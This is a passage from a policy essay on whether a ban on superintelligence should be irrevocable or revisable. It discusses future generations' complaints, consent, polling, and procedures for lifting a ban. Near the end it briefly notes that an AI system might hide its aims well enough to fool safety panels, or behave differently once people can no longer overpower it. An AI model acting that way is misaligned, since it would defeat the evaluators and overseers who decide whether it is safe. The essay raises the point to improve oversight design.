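Meyer and Roser (2009), in *Enough for the Future*, answer the problem with a different idea of harm. On this account, a policy can harm a person by causing her to exist below a certain level of well-being, which Meyer and Roser set by asking what counts as enough. Because the harm lies in her being worse off than she ought to be, we don't have to ask how she would have fared without the policy.

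If a person could be harmed only by being left without enough, stealing a rich man's car would not harm him, since he would still have plenty. Meyer's entry on intergenerational justice in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore considers a combined test, under which a policy harms someone if it leaves her without enough or makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been. A person already alive in 2027 could then complain about any loss from the ban, while a person born in 2100 could complain only if it left her without enough.

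On the figures above, the threshold account implies that nobody born under an irrevocable ban could claim that it harmed them, while all 20 billion people born after an early launch could claim that the launch harmed them. The account therefore supports objections to building superintelligence more than objections to banning it, unless people would need superintelligence to reach the threshold.

### Rights without a loss

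The philosopher James Woodward argues that a policy can violate someone's rights without making her worse off. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The agent accidentally saved Smith's life but still violated his right not to be discriminated against.

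It is harder to say which right a ban would violate. Parfit denies that people have a right to a share of any particular resource, and a right to superintelligence would be even stranger. He thinks each generation might, at most, have a right to an equal range of opportunities or an equal quality of life. People born under a ban could have a range of opportunities and a quality of life at least equal to ours.

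Parfit also doubts that people would insist on a right if they could not have existed without its violation. He recalls a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born, and their early years were hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit thinks the man could have waived any right to a better start. The philosopher David Velleman replies that being glad to have been born doesn't waive such a right.

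A case from Gregory Kavka is harder to dismiss. A couple sign a contract to conceive a child and hand it over at birth to a wealthy man as a slave. Almost everyone thinks somebody has wronged the child, even if the child's life is worth living and the child would never have existed without the contract. Critics of the rights account answer that it would also condemn an enslaved couple for having a child who would be born a slave, which seems unfair to the couple. But the person who most clearly wrongs that child is the slaveholder, who could free the child any day and does not.

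### Complaints from a position

In *Risking Future Generations*, Kumar (2018) develops an answer from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's contractualism. On this theory, we wrong a person if she could reasonably reject every principle that would allow us to treat her as we do. Kumar argues that the reasons for rejecting a principle come from the positions people may be in, such as living in the distant future, so we don't need to know who will be in them.

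Kumar applies this to another case from Parfit. A community buries nuclear waste to live somewhat better for a century. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases radiation that kills thousands of people at about the age of 40. They would never have existed without the policy, but Kumar thinks that it wronged them, and would have wronged later people even without an earthquake. A driver who speeds past a child wrongs her by putting her at risk, even if he misses her.

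This reasoning counts strongly against a reckless launch. It could also count against an irrevocable ban, because someone living under one could reject it if a revisable ban would protect others nearly as well. How well a revisable ban would protect them again depends on how likely later voters are to lift it too soon.

Martin (2024), in *Navigating Nonidentity*, objects that we owe justification to people rather than to types of people. Suppose a hospital can fund only one of two treatments for a painful disease. Treatment A works better than treatment B, but they help different patients. Future patients as a type do better with A, but a patient whom only B can help has no reason to want A, and we would misrepresent her by appealing to what is best for future patients. Similarly, a person in Parfit's depleted world has no reason of her own to wish that the community had conserved its resources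 if she would never have existed had it done so.

This is a good objection to complaints based on a comparison with how people of one's type would otherwise have fared. Martin explicitly sets aside complaints that involve no comparison, so the objection does not apply to a complaint that the woman born in 2100 can make about how others are treating her now.

### Accepting the conclusion

The philosopher David Boonin accepts that choices like depletion are not wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks our intuition mistakenly tells us otherwise because people who are badly off have usually been made worse off by something, and we forget that cases like depletion are different. But philosophers have kept this difference in mind for decades, and most still think depletion is wrong.

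Boonin's view would excuse the builders as well as the lawmakers, provided that later people had lives worth living. Even so, it would show only that the lawmakers of 2027 had not wronged later people by depriving them of something, not that later people must obey the ban. Someone whose parents met through Erasmus owes her existence to the program, but nobody thinks this obliges her to support it or bars her from voting to abolish it.

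### Being deprived and being ruled

A person born under an irrevocable ban could make two complaints. She could say that the ban deprived her of the benefits of superintelligence, which requires comparing her life with the one she would otherwise have had. Or she could say that officials are ruling her by a law that she and her fellow citizens have no lawful way to change. This second complaint requires no such comparison and doesn't depend on how well off she is. It resembles the republican objection to domination.

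People born in a well-run colony have a claim to the vote even if they would not exist without the colony and are richer than they would be under a government of their own. Many of their parents may have met because of the colony's railways and towns.

Parfit's doubts about rights have less force here. The man who wrote to *The Times* could never have had an older mother, so nobody could have given him the start in life that he missed. But other people can give the woman born in 2100 a say in the law while she is alive. They need only open a lawful way to lift the ban. So they can fulfill her right to a say, and she can insist on it while being glad that she was born. Even if some of her neighbors waived their own right, they could not waive hers.

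A person whose life went well under an irrevocable ban could still object to having had no say in it, though one might reply that having a say matters only because it leads to better laws. People can reasonably want to make their own decisions about important matters as well as to get good results. Most of us, for example, would object if a stranger took control of our savings without permission, even if he invested them better than we could.

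Other people's claim to safety can outweigh this complaint, as it can Jefferson's objection, but only while superintelligence threatens them.

The complaint also applies to those who build superintelligence. People under the control of a superintelligence or its owners would have lost their say over nearly everything, not just one technology. An early launch could therefore wrong later people much more seriously than an irrevocable ban would, even if the non-identity problem defeats every complaint about lost benefits.

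### The people who keep the ban in force

The non-identity problem can excuse only people who act before the person affected is conceived. Suppose researchers have shown by 2100 how to build superintelligence safely, but parliament votes to keep a revisable ban. A 50-year-old man with early dementia will exist whichever way the vote goes. If lifting the ban would have led to a cure in time, parliament has made him worse off and owes him a reason. Every later parliament that keeps the ban will also owe its own contemporaries a reason.

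Officials under an irrevocable ban would say they had no lawful power to lift it, but they would still choose each day to enforce it. A prosecutor who sends a researcher to prison in 2126 makes her worse off than if he had left her alone. He can't answer her complaint by pointing out that without the ban her grandparents would never have met and she would not exist.

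## Whose consent a permanent global ban would need

Officials enforcing a worldwide ban in 2126 would owe an explanation to everyone they enforce it against, including people in countries that never wanted it. Those people might have no complaint if their own governments, or a large enough share of humanity, had agreed to the ban. But it is unclear whose agreement should count, or how much of it a permanent ban would need.

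### Everyone affected, everyone subject, or every state

A natural answer is that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that we can't identify the affected people before choosing the voters, because whom a decision affects depends on what the voters decide, and that depends on who they are. He concluded that we would have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which for most questions means nearly everybody in the world.

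Mongolians have a far stronger case for a vote on superintelligence than on parking charges in Leeds, because a failed launch in California could kill them. Goodin's rule therefore counts against a treaty that the United States and China could change alone, as they could under MIRI's November 2025 draft, and equally against a launch that one company decides on. The rule does not settle how much each vote should weigh. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that people should have power in proportion to their stakes. A teenager would live under a ban for longer than her grandfather, but he may have more to lose from waiting if he has a disease that superintelligence could cure.

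The rule is hard to apply to the unborn. A permanent ban would affect them more than anyone, because nearly everyone who ever lived under it would be born after it passed. They can't vote on it, and the decision helps determine which of them will exist.

A narrower rule gives a say to everyone who must obey a law. The American political scientist Robert Dahl defended a version of it for the adult residents of a country in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). Under this rule, Mongolians could vote on a ban enforced in Mongolia. The rule has a serious gap, because they would have no say over an American company's launch, which doesn't require them to obey anything. But it deals better with the unborn. Someone born in 2100 would become subject to the ban as she grew up. She could have a say then if the ban were revisable, but she would have to obey an irrevocable ban without ever having one.

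International law requires the consent of states and assumes that a government can consent for its citizens. This is practical, but it treats Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, as the equal of India. Two-thirds of the members of the United Nations could in theory represent only about 8 percent of the world's population. Many governments also have a weak claim to speak for their citizens. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy worldwide, estimated in its 2025 report that 72 percent of people lived under autocracies. An autocratic government's consent to a ban is weak evidence that its citizens agree, and weaker evidence that later generations will.

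### States that refuse

Browne (2026), a former British defense secretary, argues that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, because no state has an interest in a technology that nobody can control and that would strip every state of its sovereignty. This is a good argument for banning superintelligence while it is uncontrollable, but governments are still a long way from acting on it. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reports that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration in September that AI must stay under human control. These are about one in nine UN members, and their declaration states a principle without banning anything. The day after they adopted it, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

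If consent has to come from states, a treaty cannot bind a country that stays out. If everyone affected should have a say, that country's citizens can vote on the ban but cannot veto it, since their refusal would endanger everybody else. But the world's people have never agreed to form a single electorate, so it is doubtful that outvoting a country would oblige it to comply.

If a state has not consented to the ban, other states might still be entitled to stop it from building superintelligence. But they would be acting in self-defense, which justifies force only while there is a danger and so can't replace consent to a permanent ban.

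### How large a majority permanence requires

In 2006 Floridians amended their state constitution to require 60 percent of the vote for later amendments. Just under 58 percent voted for the change. Removing the 60 percent rule would therefore take a larger share of the vote than adopting it did.

In *Symmetric Entrenchment* (2003), a reply to Posner and Vermeule, the American law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport argue that a rule that needs a supermajority for its repeal should need the same supermajority for its adoption. Otherwise a vote to adopt a ban in 2027 would count for more than a vote to repeal it in 2057. A larger majority is also less likely to be a single faction protecting itself before it loses power, like the 51 percent in Elster's imaginary assembly.

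The principle allows an entrenched ban if the majority that enacts it is at least as large as the majority needed to repeal it. It rules out an irrevocable ban, which no later majority could repeal. Even if everyone alive voted for such a ban, they would be setting a stricter requirement for their successors than they had met themselves.

But a high threshold favors whoever is already building superintelligence. Suppose that 60 percent of voters want a ban. If a ban needs two-thirds, it fails, and companies that never needed anyone's permission carry on. The minority has then decided for everyone, possibly for good. Melissa Schwartzberg, who criticized unamendable laws, similarly argues in *Counting the Many* (2013) that supermajority rules give an unfair advantage to the status quo, which in this case is a race to build superintelligence.

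Arms control shows what can happen when a treaty requires particular states to consent and when it does not. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named states, including every nuclear-armed country, have ratified it. The United States, China and several others have not, so it has never entered into force. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons needed only 50 ratifications from any states and took effect in 2021, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

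One option is to adopt the ban by an ordinary majority, let an ordinary majority repeal it, and require broader support only to entrench it. Austria did this with nuclear power. In November 1978, 50.5 percent of voters opposed opening a finished power station at Zwentendorf, and parliament then banned nuclear power by statute. In 1999, after two decades under the ban, parliament added it to the constitution, which required a two-thirds majority. Unlike Austria's ban, a ban on superintelligence would depend on what other countries did, but a worldwide ban could also start with ordinary majorities and seek broader support before being entrenched.

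### What the polls show

The best-known poll comes from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2025 statement. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until somebody had shown that people could control it safely. Only 5 percent wanted it developed as quickly as possible.

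The full results, in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), separate the two groups inside the 64 percent. Thirty percent of the sample said "never", which leaves about 34 percent who would accept superhuman AI once it was safe. Another 16 percent were content for companies to develop it under present conditions, so about half of the sample would accept it now or later. FLI's press release described the whole 64 percent as wanting development to wait for scientific agreement on safety, and did not mention those who had said "never". Hardin also quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes everyone who was unsure and everyone content to leave development to companies.

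Only one poll seems to have covered a permanent ban. In September 2026, Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders–Casar bill. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 percent supported it, including 63 percent of Republicans, and 25 percent opposed it. But the question combined the permanent ban with the temporary pause, so voters who liked the pause but had doubts about the ban had to accept or reject both. The poll also does not show whether supporters would deny their grandchildren the power to repeal the ban.

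Other pollsters have asked about bans of unstated length or about slowing AI in general. Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* and Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* cover two earlier YouGov surveys. In September 2026, Public First polled people in six countries for Politico. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) gives the American results, and Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) gives the range across all six countries. Three more American polls followed within weeks, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

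| Date and sample | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023, 1,118 Americans | Should regulation actively prevent superintelligence? | 63% yes | Vox |
| Published February 2025, 2,344 British adults | Ban the development of "smarter-than-human" AI? | 60% in favor | Slashdot |
| 13–15 September 2026, 2,064 American adults | Pause AI to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue | Blaze Media |
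| Same dates, over 2,000 people each in the US, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain | Same question | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue | Irtafax |
| 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 American adults | How should AI development proceed? | Most want it slower, very few want it stopped | CBS News |
| Four days to 20 September 2026, 1,277 American adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad | The Straits Times |
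| Published October 2026, American adults | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow | Los Angeles Times |

Support depends a good deal on how the question is worded. In Britain, 60 percent backed a ban on smarter-than-human AI, but in ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) 73 percent favored halting the "quick development" of superintelligence. News reports can also change what a poll appears to have asked. The 2023 poll asked about actively preventing superintelligence, but the headline of PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* changed this to preventing it "from ever being achieved."

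Campaigners paid for several of these surveys. ControlAI wants a treaty against superintelligence, and the AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the 2023 poll, favors regulation. FLI's respondents first read that superhuman AI might follow expert-level AI within weeks, and that it could bring "enormous benefits" or "extreme risks". That description is reasonably balanced, and some explanation was necessary, but people who had read nothing might have answered differently.

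Pollsters with no stake in a ban also find a worried public. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival. The campaigners therefore didn't invent the concern, though their questions may exaggerate how many people would support a ban because of it. The 2023 and 2025 polls came before the hack of Hugging Face, so the concern isn't only a reaction to that either.

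Polls are less clear about the young, who would live under a ban the longest. The Los Angeles Times reports more concern about AI among people under 30 than among those over 60. In the FLI survey, however, the people willing to let companies build superhuman AI were younger than average. None of these polls covers China, India or any country in Africa. The six countries in the Politico poll have about one-twelfth of the world's population.

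Together, the polls show broad support in several rich democracies for slowing AI down, and probably for banning superintelligence until it is safe, but they don't show majority support for banning it forever.

### Treaties, referendums and assemblies

A poll can't authorize a ban, because the people who answer it aren't deciding anything. Treaty ratification can, but it usually leaves the decision to a government and its parliament. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, and voters may have chosen their senators for reasons unrelated to the ban.

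A referendum would ask people directly for their consent, but no worldwide electoral roll exists. The nearest equivalent would be a treaty that each country joined only after a national vote. Autocratic governments would rig their votes. Even in a free country, voters would have to judge a technical question that many have barely considered. In a British survey published by the Center for Data Innovation (2024), 40 percent of adults did not know that leading AI laboratories were trying to build superintelligence.

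Citizens' assemblies are meant to deal with this problem. Organizers choose people by lot, give them time and evidence, and ask for their considered view. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a similar exercise on AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Participants studied briefing materials, met online in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. They generally accepted chatbots that behaved like humans or remembered past conversations, as long as users knew about it. The share of Americans who thought AI had a positive impact rose from just under half to just over half.

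That small change suggests that discussion doesn't necessarily make people more hostile to AI. But the forum was about chatbots, and Meta, which builds them, helped choose the subject. An assembly on superintelligence would need a sponsor that was neither building it nor campaigning against it.

An assembly chosen by lot has no authority to consent for everybody else, so it works best as preparation for a vote. Ireland used one this way to reconsider its near-total ban on abortion, which about 67 percent of voters had added to the constitution in 1983. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 citizens spent five weekends on the question and recommended change, and in 2018 about 66 percent of voters chose to repeal the ban. Nobody under 53 had been old enough to vote in 1983. The two-thirds majority that year did not settle the matter for the next generation, which could lawfully decide again under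 the constitution.

### Speaking for people not yet born

Some governments have appointed people to speak for later generations. Wales created the post of Future Generations Commissioner in a 2015 act. The commissioner can review how public bodies consider the long term and recommend changes. A body that rejects a recommendation must explain why, but the commissioner cannot overrule it. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, and the Welsh government dropped the plan in 2019, though its cost was also a reason.

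Finland's parliament has had a Committee for the Future since 1993. Its 17 members are ordinary legislators who examine long-term trends and respond to the government's reports on them, but they have no veto. Israel's parliament went further in 2001 with a commissioner who could in effect delay bills by asking for time to study them. Nobody replaced him when his term ended in 2006.

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, in which governments promised to take future people's needs and interests into account. The declaration is not legally binding and creates no office that could approve or block a treaty.

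If governments gave such a representative real power and asked her to consent to an irrevocable ban, she could not consult the people she spoke for, and they could never dismiss her. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin observed that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Similarly, her consent would be an informed guess about their interests rather than their agreement.

We let people make some irreversible decisions for others. Parents may agree to drastic surgery to save a baby's life, because she would die if they waited for her to decide. But they may not have her sterilized just because they expect her to be happier without children. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, which means that parents should keep important choices open until their children can make them.

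By this standard, a representative of future people should refuse a launch of superintelligence that could end their power to choose, and should accept a revisable ban. She could accept an irrevocable ban only if nothing weaker would keep them safe. But different generations may want opposite things, because lifting the ban in 2060 might suit the people alive then and kill those alive in 2090. She could insist on strict safeguards, but she could not know in the 2020s that the people of 2060 would be wrong to lift the ban.

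### Nobody has authorized superintelligence either

Supporters of a ban may find this demand for consent one-sided. Hardin quotes Aguirre as complaining that nobody developing these systems "has been asking humanity if this is OK", and adding that FLI did ask. FLI surveyed only 2,000 Americans, but the complaint is fair. Vox likewise objects that a handful of chief executives have decided for everyone else that such systems should exist. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that which technologies are worth building is a political question that people mistake for a technical one. It adds that when only large corporations promote their visions of the future, whose values win becomes a matter of "power divorced from legitimacy".

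Companies can reply that inventors in a free society don't need permission, and that whoever wants to forbid an invention has to give the reason. Nobody voted on the printing press or the smartphone. That presumption is sensible for most inventions, but much weaker for those that risk other people's lives without their agreement, which is why governments license new drugs and nuclear reactors before anyone uses them. A company whose own scientists think its product might kill everyone has a weak case for treating the public's silence as consent. In FLI's survey, about three-quarters of Americans wanted AI regulated like pharmaceuticals.

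The burden of getting authorization therefore falls first on the builders. This also helps when neither side has enough votes for a permanent decision. If a permanent decision either way requires two-thirds of voters, and 60 percent want a ban while 40 percent want to build, the builders have to wait and the question stays open. People will die during that wait if superintelligence could have saved them, so somebody must also have the power to approve building it.

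A permanent ban may still need a mandate of its own. The towns below a proposed dam can insist that nobody builds it without their agreement. But if they forbid any dam on the river forever, they are also deciding for their great-grandchildren, some of whom may want one.

The principle that a rule should be as hard to adopt as to repeal also applies to building superintelligence. An ordinary majority could approve a superintelligence that people could switch off whenever they chose, just as it could pass a ban that its successors could lift. But a launch that nobody could reverse would require the same unattainable majority as an irrevocable ban.

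## How a ban could last and still be open to revision

If an ordinary majority can lift a ban on superintelligence, it may do so while building superintelligence is still unsafe. Supporters of an irrevocable ban want to rule out this wrongful repeal. But if anyone ever learns to build superintelligence safely, an irrevocable ban makes wrongful retention certain, meaning that the ban stays in place after building has become safe.

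Legislators can't avoid both errors by being strict, because most rules that make one rarer make the other more common. They can still consider how likely each error is, how much harm it would do, and whether some procedures make both rarer.

### How small risks add up

Even careful successors may slip eventually. If there is a 2 percent chance in each decade that they lift the ban by mistake, the chance that they keep it through one decade is 98 percent, through two decades 0.98 × 0.98, and so on. With *p* for the chance per decade and *n* for the number of decades, the chance of a wrongful repeal at some point is:

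1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Chance per decade | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 64% |
| 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 10% |

A risk that looks negligible to one generation is therefore more likely than not to materialize over 500 years. This is probably the best argument for making a ban very hard to lift.

The formula assumes that the decades are independent and equally risky, but legislators may learn from near misses. If the chance of wrongful repeal started at 2 percent and halved every decade, the total would stay below about 4 percent however long the ban lasted. The 64 percent figure also assumes that superintelligence stays unsafe for all 500 years. If researchers made it safe after 50 years, the risk of wrongful repeal would stop growing at about 10 percent, and the only possible error after that would be wrongful retention.

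A ban could also be wrongly kept after building superintelligence becomes safe. Perhaps legislators would then have a 20 percent chance in each decade of recognizing this and lifting the ban, which would take them 50 years on average. If a stricter repeal rule divided both this chance and the chance of wrongful repeal in each decade by ten, the risk of wrongful repeal over five centuries would fall from 64 percent to 10 percent. But people would wait an average of 500 years for a superintelligence that was already safe to build.

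### Successors who make mistakes

The earlier comparison of building and banning assumed successors who learned the truth and acted on it. To allow for mistakes, let *e* be the probability that they approve a system that is in fact unsafe. The other numbers stay the same: a safe superintelligence is worth 100, a catastrophe costs 1,000, the chance that the system is unsafe is 10 percent, and delay takes a tenth off whatever follows. A safe system then contributes 0.9 × 100, or 90, and an unsafe one costs 0.1 × 1,000 × *e*, or 100*e*. The revisable ban is worth:

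0.9 × (90 − 100*e*)

An irrevocable ban is worth 0, so it is the better choice only if *e* is above 0.9, meaning that successors would approve more than nine in ten of the unsafe systems put before them.

If a catastrophe costs 10,000, the revisable ban is worth 0.9 × (90 − 1,000*e*), and the irrevocable ban wins once *e* is above 0.09. At a cost of a million, it wins if successors would approve even one unsafe system in 1,100. (The earlier example did not reduce the cost of a catastrophe that came after a delay. Doing the same here would lower the first two limits to 0.81 and 0.081.)

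So someone who puts the catastrophe at 10,000 can support an irrevocable ban while expecting our successors to misjudge only one unsafe system in ten. The same person should worry about a ban that is reconsidered repeatedly. If superintelligence stays unsafe for five centuries, a 0.2 percent risk of such a mistake per decade gives an *e* of about 0.095, just over the limit. Over a single century it gives 0.02, which makes the revisable ban much better.

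The calculation gives no value to self-government and ignores the other dangers that a superintelligence might have helped people survive. It assumes that an irrevocable ban would hold, although few constitutions last fifty years and a secret laboratory might not obey the ban. It also treats *e* as a fixed number, but *e* depends on how people decide. Before taking the choice away from later generations, we should see how far better procedures could reduce their mistakes.

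### Reviews and expiry dates

Existing treaties give drafters little guidance on when a ban should end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined arms control and environmental treaties, including the Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement. None sets out particular criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Their exit provisions mostly cover a state that wants to withdraw before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

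A scheduled review is the mildest option. Every ten years, say, a commission would publish the evidence and the legislature would have to vote on whether to lift the ban. If the vote failed or the legislature deadlocked, the ban would continue. Scheduled reviews make wrongful retention less likely, because the legislature must consider repeal even when nobody has a motive to campaign on it. But each review also carries a risk of wrongful repeal. If that risk is 2 percent, holding reviews every five years instead of every ten raises the chance of at least one wrongful repeal over five centuries from 64 to 87 percent.

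A ban that expires unless legislators renew it reverses the default. Such a ban is less likely to be kept wrongly, since supporters have to win a new vote each time, but Madison's objections to expiring laws apply. Finke sees some advantages in a fixed term because nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived, and states have used such terms before. But he says lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure. To reduce the risk that the ban lapses through deadlock, legislators could provide that it continues for two more years if no vote takes place, so that only a decision against renewal could end it.

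Finke recommends combining a fixed-term agreement with a new organization, founded at the start, that would then specify the conditions for safe development. The people who wrote the conditions would know more than we do, but the first signatories would not know what they had agreed to, and some might refuse to sign for that reason.

### Two votes and several judges

Some constitutions require two votes with an election in between to pass an amendment, and a ban could require the same for repeal. Legislators could also require experts with no stake in the result to examine and certify a proposed system first. Both procedures add judges, and their effect depends on how the judges' answers are combined.

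The table is for hypothetical panels that each approve 10 percent of unsafe systems and 80 percent of safe ones, and that make their mistakes independently. The last column uses the example above with a loss of 10,000 from a catastrophe, and now also allows for successors who refuse safe systems.

| Who must approve | Unsafe systems approved | Safe systems refused | Value of the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
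| One panel | 10% | 20% | −25 |
| Both of two panels | 1% | 36% | 43 |
| Any two of three panels | 2.8% | 10.4% | 47 |
| All three panels | 0.1% | 48.8% | 41 |
| Nobody can (irrevocable ban) | 0% | 100% | 0 |

The irrevocable ban is better than the revisable one if a single panel decides on repeal, but worse under the other three procedures. Requiring a second approval makes wrongful repeal ten times rarer but nearly doubles the share of safe systems that people never get. A majority of three panels makes both errors rarer than a single panel does, for the same reason that Condorcet's larger juries did better. But if the harm from a catastrophe were set at a million, even requiring all three panels to agree would not be a strong enough safeguard.

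Repeated checks add little protection unless they are independent. A system that hides its aims well enough to fool one panel will probably fool the others if they run the same tests, so three panels would be hardly better than one. The panels would need different methods and funders. Likewise, a second vote by the same legislators a month later would add little to the first. An election between the votes would bring in new legislators, and a gap of several years would allow time for new evidence.

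If the system really is safe, a five-year gap between votes would mean 30 million preventable deaths, using the earlier illustration of six million a year.

Requiring two votes five years apart to lift the ban also fits badly with a treaty that is easy to leave. Finke recommends letting a state withdraw on four months' notice if, for example, a country outside the agreement is about to catch up, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. If any member could leave that quickly, governments in a hurry would leave rather than wait for the votes. A two-vote rule therefore needs a withdrawal clause that is almost as demanding, or some other way to deal with a country outside the treaty that is catching up.

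The officials who certify that a superintelligence is safe should also be separate from those who enforce the ban. Congress could ask the department in the Sanders–Casar bill whether a superintelligence was safe, but officials who had spent their careers preventing superintelligence would have a personal interest in finding it unsafe.

### Lifting in stages

Legislators could lift a ban in stages. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². Governments could begin by raising the upper limit tenfold, study the new systems for some years, and lower the limit again if the tests went badly. This would reduce the harm from wrongly repealing the ban, because people could catch the error while the systems were still weak. It would also reduce the harm from wrongly keeping the ban, because people could start using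 helpful systems before anyone had answered the hardest questions.

The United States has taken roughly this approach to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. It stopped funding some of them in 2014, resumed funding in 2017 with case-by-case review, and restricted the work again in 2025. It could change its policy because it still had authority over the laboratories.

A fixed limit on computing power also becomes less strict as training an equally capable AI system takes less computing power. At the threefold yearly gain assumed earlier, leaving the limit unchanged for about two years has the same effect as raising it tenfold. It may therefore be better to define the stages by what systems can do.

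A system that obeys people while they can overpower it may behave differently once they can't. The early stages therefore provide the weakest evidence about the last one, where a mistake would be permanent. Lifting the ban in stages postpones the decision about whether to allow that last stage and improves the information behind it, but someone still has to make the decision.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants stages without a ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports his proposal of November 2026. It includes independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, and possibly a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help to develop its successor. He considers a halt neither feasible nor desirable. His company would profit from continuing, but many people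 with nothing to gain share his view. The main difference from a staged ban is that development continues by default unless a company fails a requirement. If tests took more than 90 days to reveal a problem, the wait would already have ended.

### The FLI conditions as a lifting rule

FLI's two conditions for lifting the prohibition, as Hardin quotes them, are broad scientific consensus that superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in. The first guards against experts being wrong or bought, and the second against a launch the public never wanted. But a legislature couldn't apply either condition as written.

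Somebody must choose which scientists to ask when measuring scientific consensus. A survey of all AI researchers would include many whose employers stand to profit, while a survey of safety specialists would include many who entered the field because they were already afraid of AI. Somebody must also decide how much agreement counts as broad. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI came to outperform humans at every task. The other 62 percent do not clearly form a consensus on safety, since many of them may have put the chance at 5 percent.

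The words "will be done" raise a further difficulty, because scientists might agree that a safe method exists but doubt that a particular company would follow it.

A council of experts could answer a narrower question, but the drafters would have to pick the right one. Finke considers asking the council for the probability of catastrophe with and without the restrictions, but notes that governments may be more or less cautious than the council and may resent being bound by its answer. The alternative is a list of technical problems to solve first, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Everyone could see when researchers had solved them, but they might turn out to be the wrong problems. Finke also expects both sides to game any condition. Companies would work to meet its exact wording whether or not the danger had passed, and others would spend money to keep the restrictions in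 place after the danger had passed.

Public buy-in is easier to measure but just as hard to define. In a Quinnipiac poll reported in El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, 30 percent of Americans wanted to pause powerful AI until somebody could assess its safety, 47 percent wanted to slow it down for the same purpose, 14 percent preferred the current pace and 5 percent a faster one. An official could defend a ban by citing the 77 percent who favored a pause or a slowdown, or argue for lifting it by citing CBS News's finding that few Americans want development to stop. A usable rule would set the question, the electorate and the required majority before anyone knew the result. A referendum held after certification would do this better than a poll.

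Voters' answers would depend heavily on whether they believed the certifiers. In the poll reported by the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten Americans said it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An assurance of safety from the developers would therefore do little to persuade voters.

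The conditions might never be met. A minority of scientists could withhold their agreement indefinitely, or the prohibition could stop the research that would settle the question. Voters might also accept that superintelligence was safe and still refuse it to protect their jobs or their religion. Their refusal wouldn't be an error, provided that the next electorate could choose differently. The first two outcomes would be errors, and the ban could limit them by allowing the legislature to rewrite the conditions if they remained unmet after thirty years.

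### Tegmark and Ball

In November 2025, FLI's president, Max Tegmark, defended the statement in a podcast debate with Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to the host Shapira's transcript of the debate, Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), Tegmark said that FLI had left the statement vague on purpose, and that FLI meant it to create the political will for a law whose details experts could then work out.

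The law Tegmark has in mind would work like drug approval. A company would have to show independent experts with no money at stake that the benefits of its system outweighed the harms. He compares this with nuclear power, where he says a company must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years before it may start building. The law would not need to define superintelligence, because it would list the harms a developer had to rule out. He accepts that societies usually learn from accidents, as they did with cars, but thinks this approach fails when even one accident is too many.

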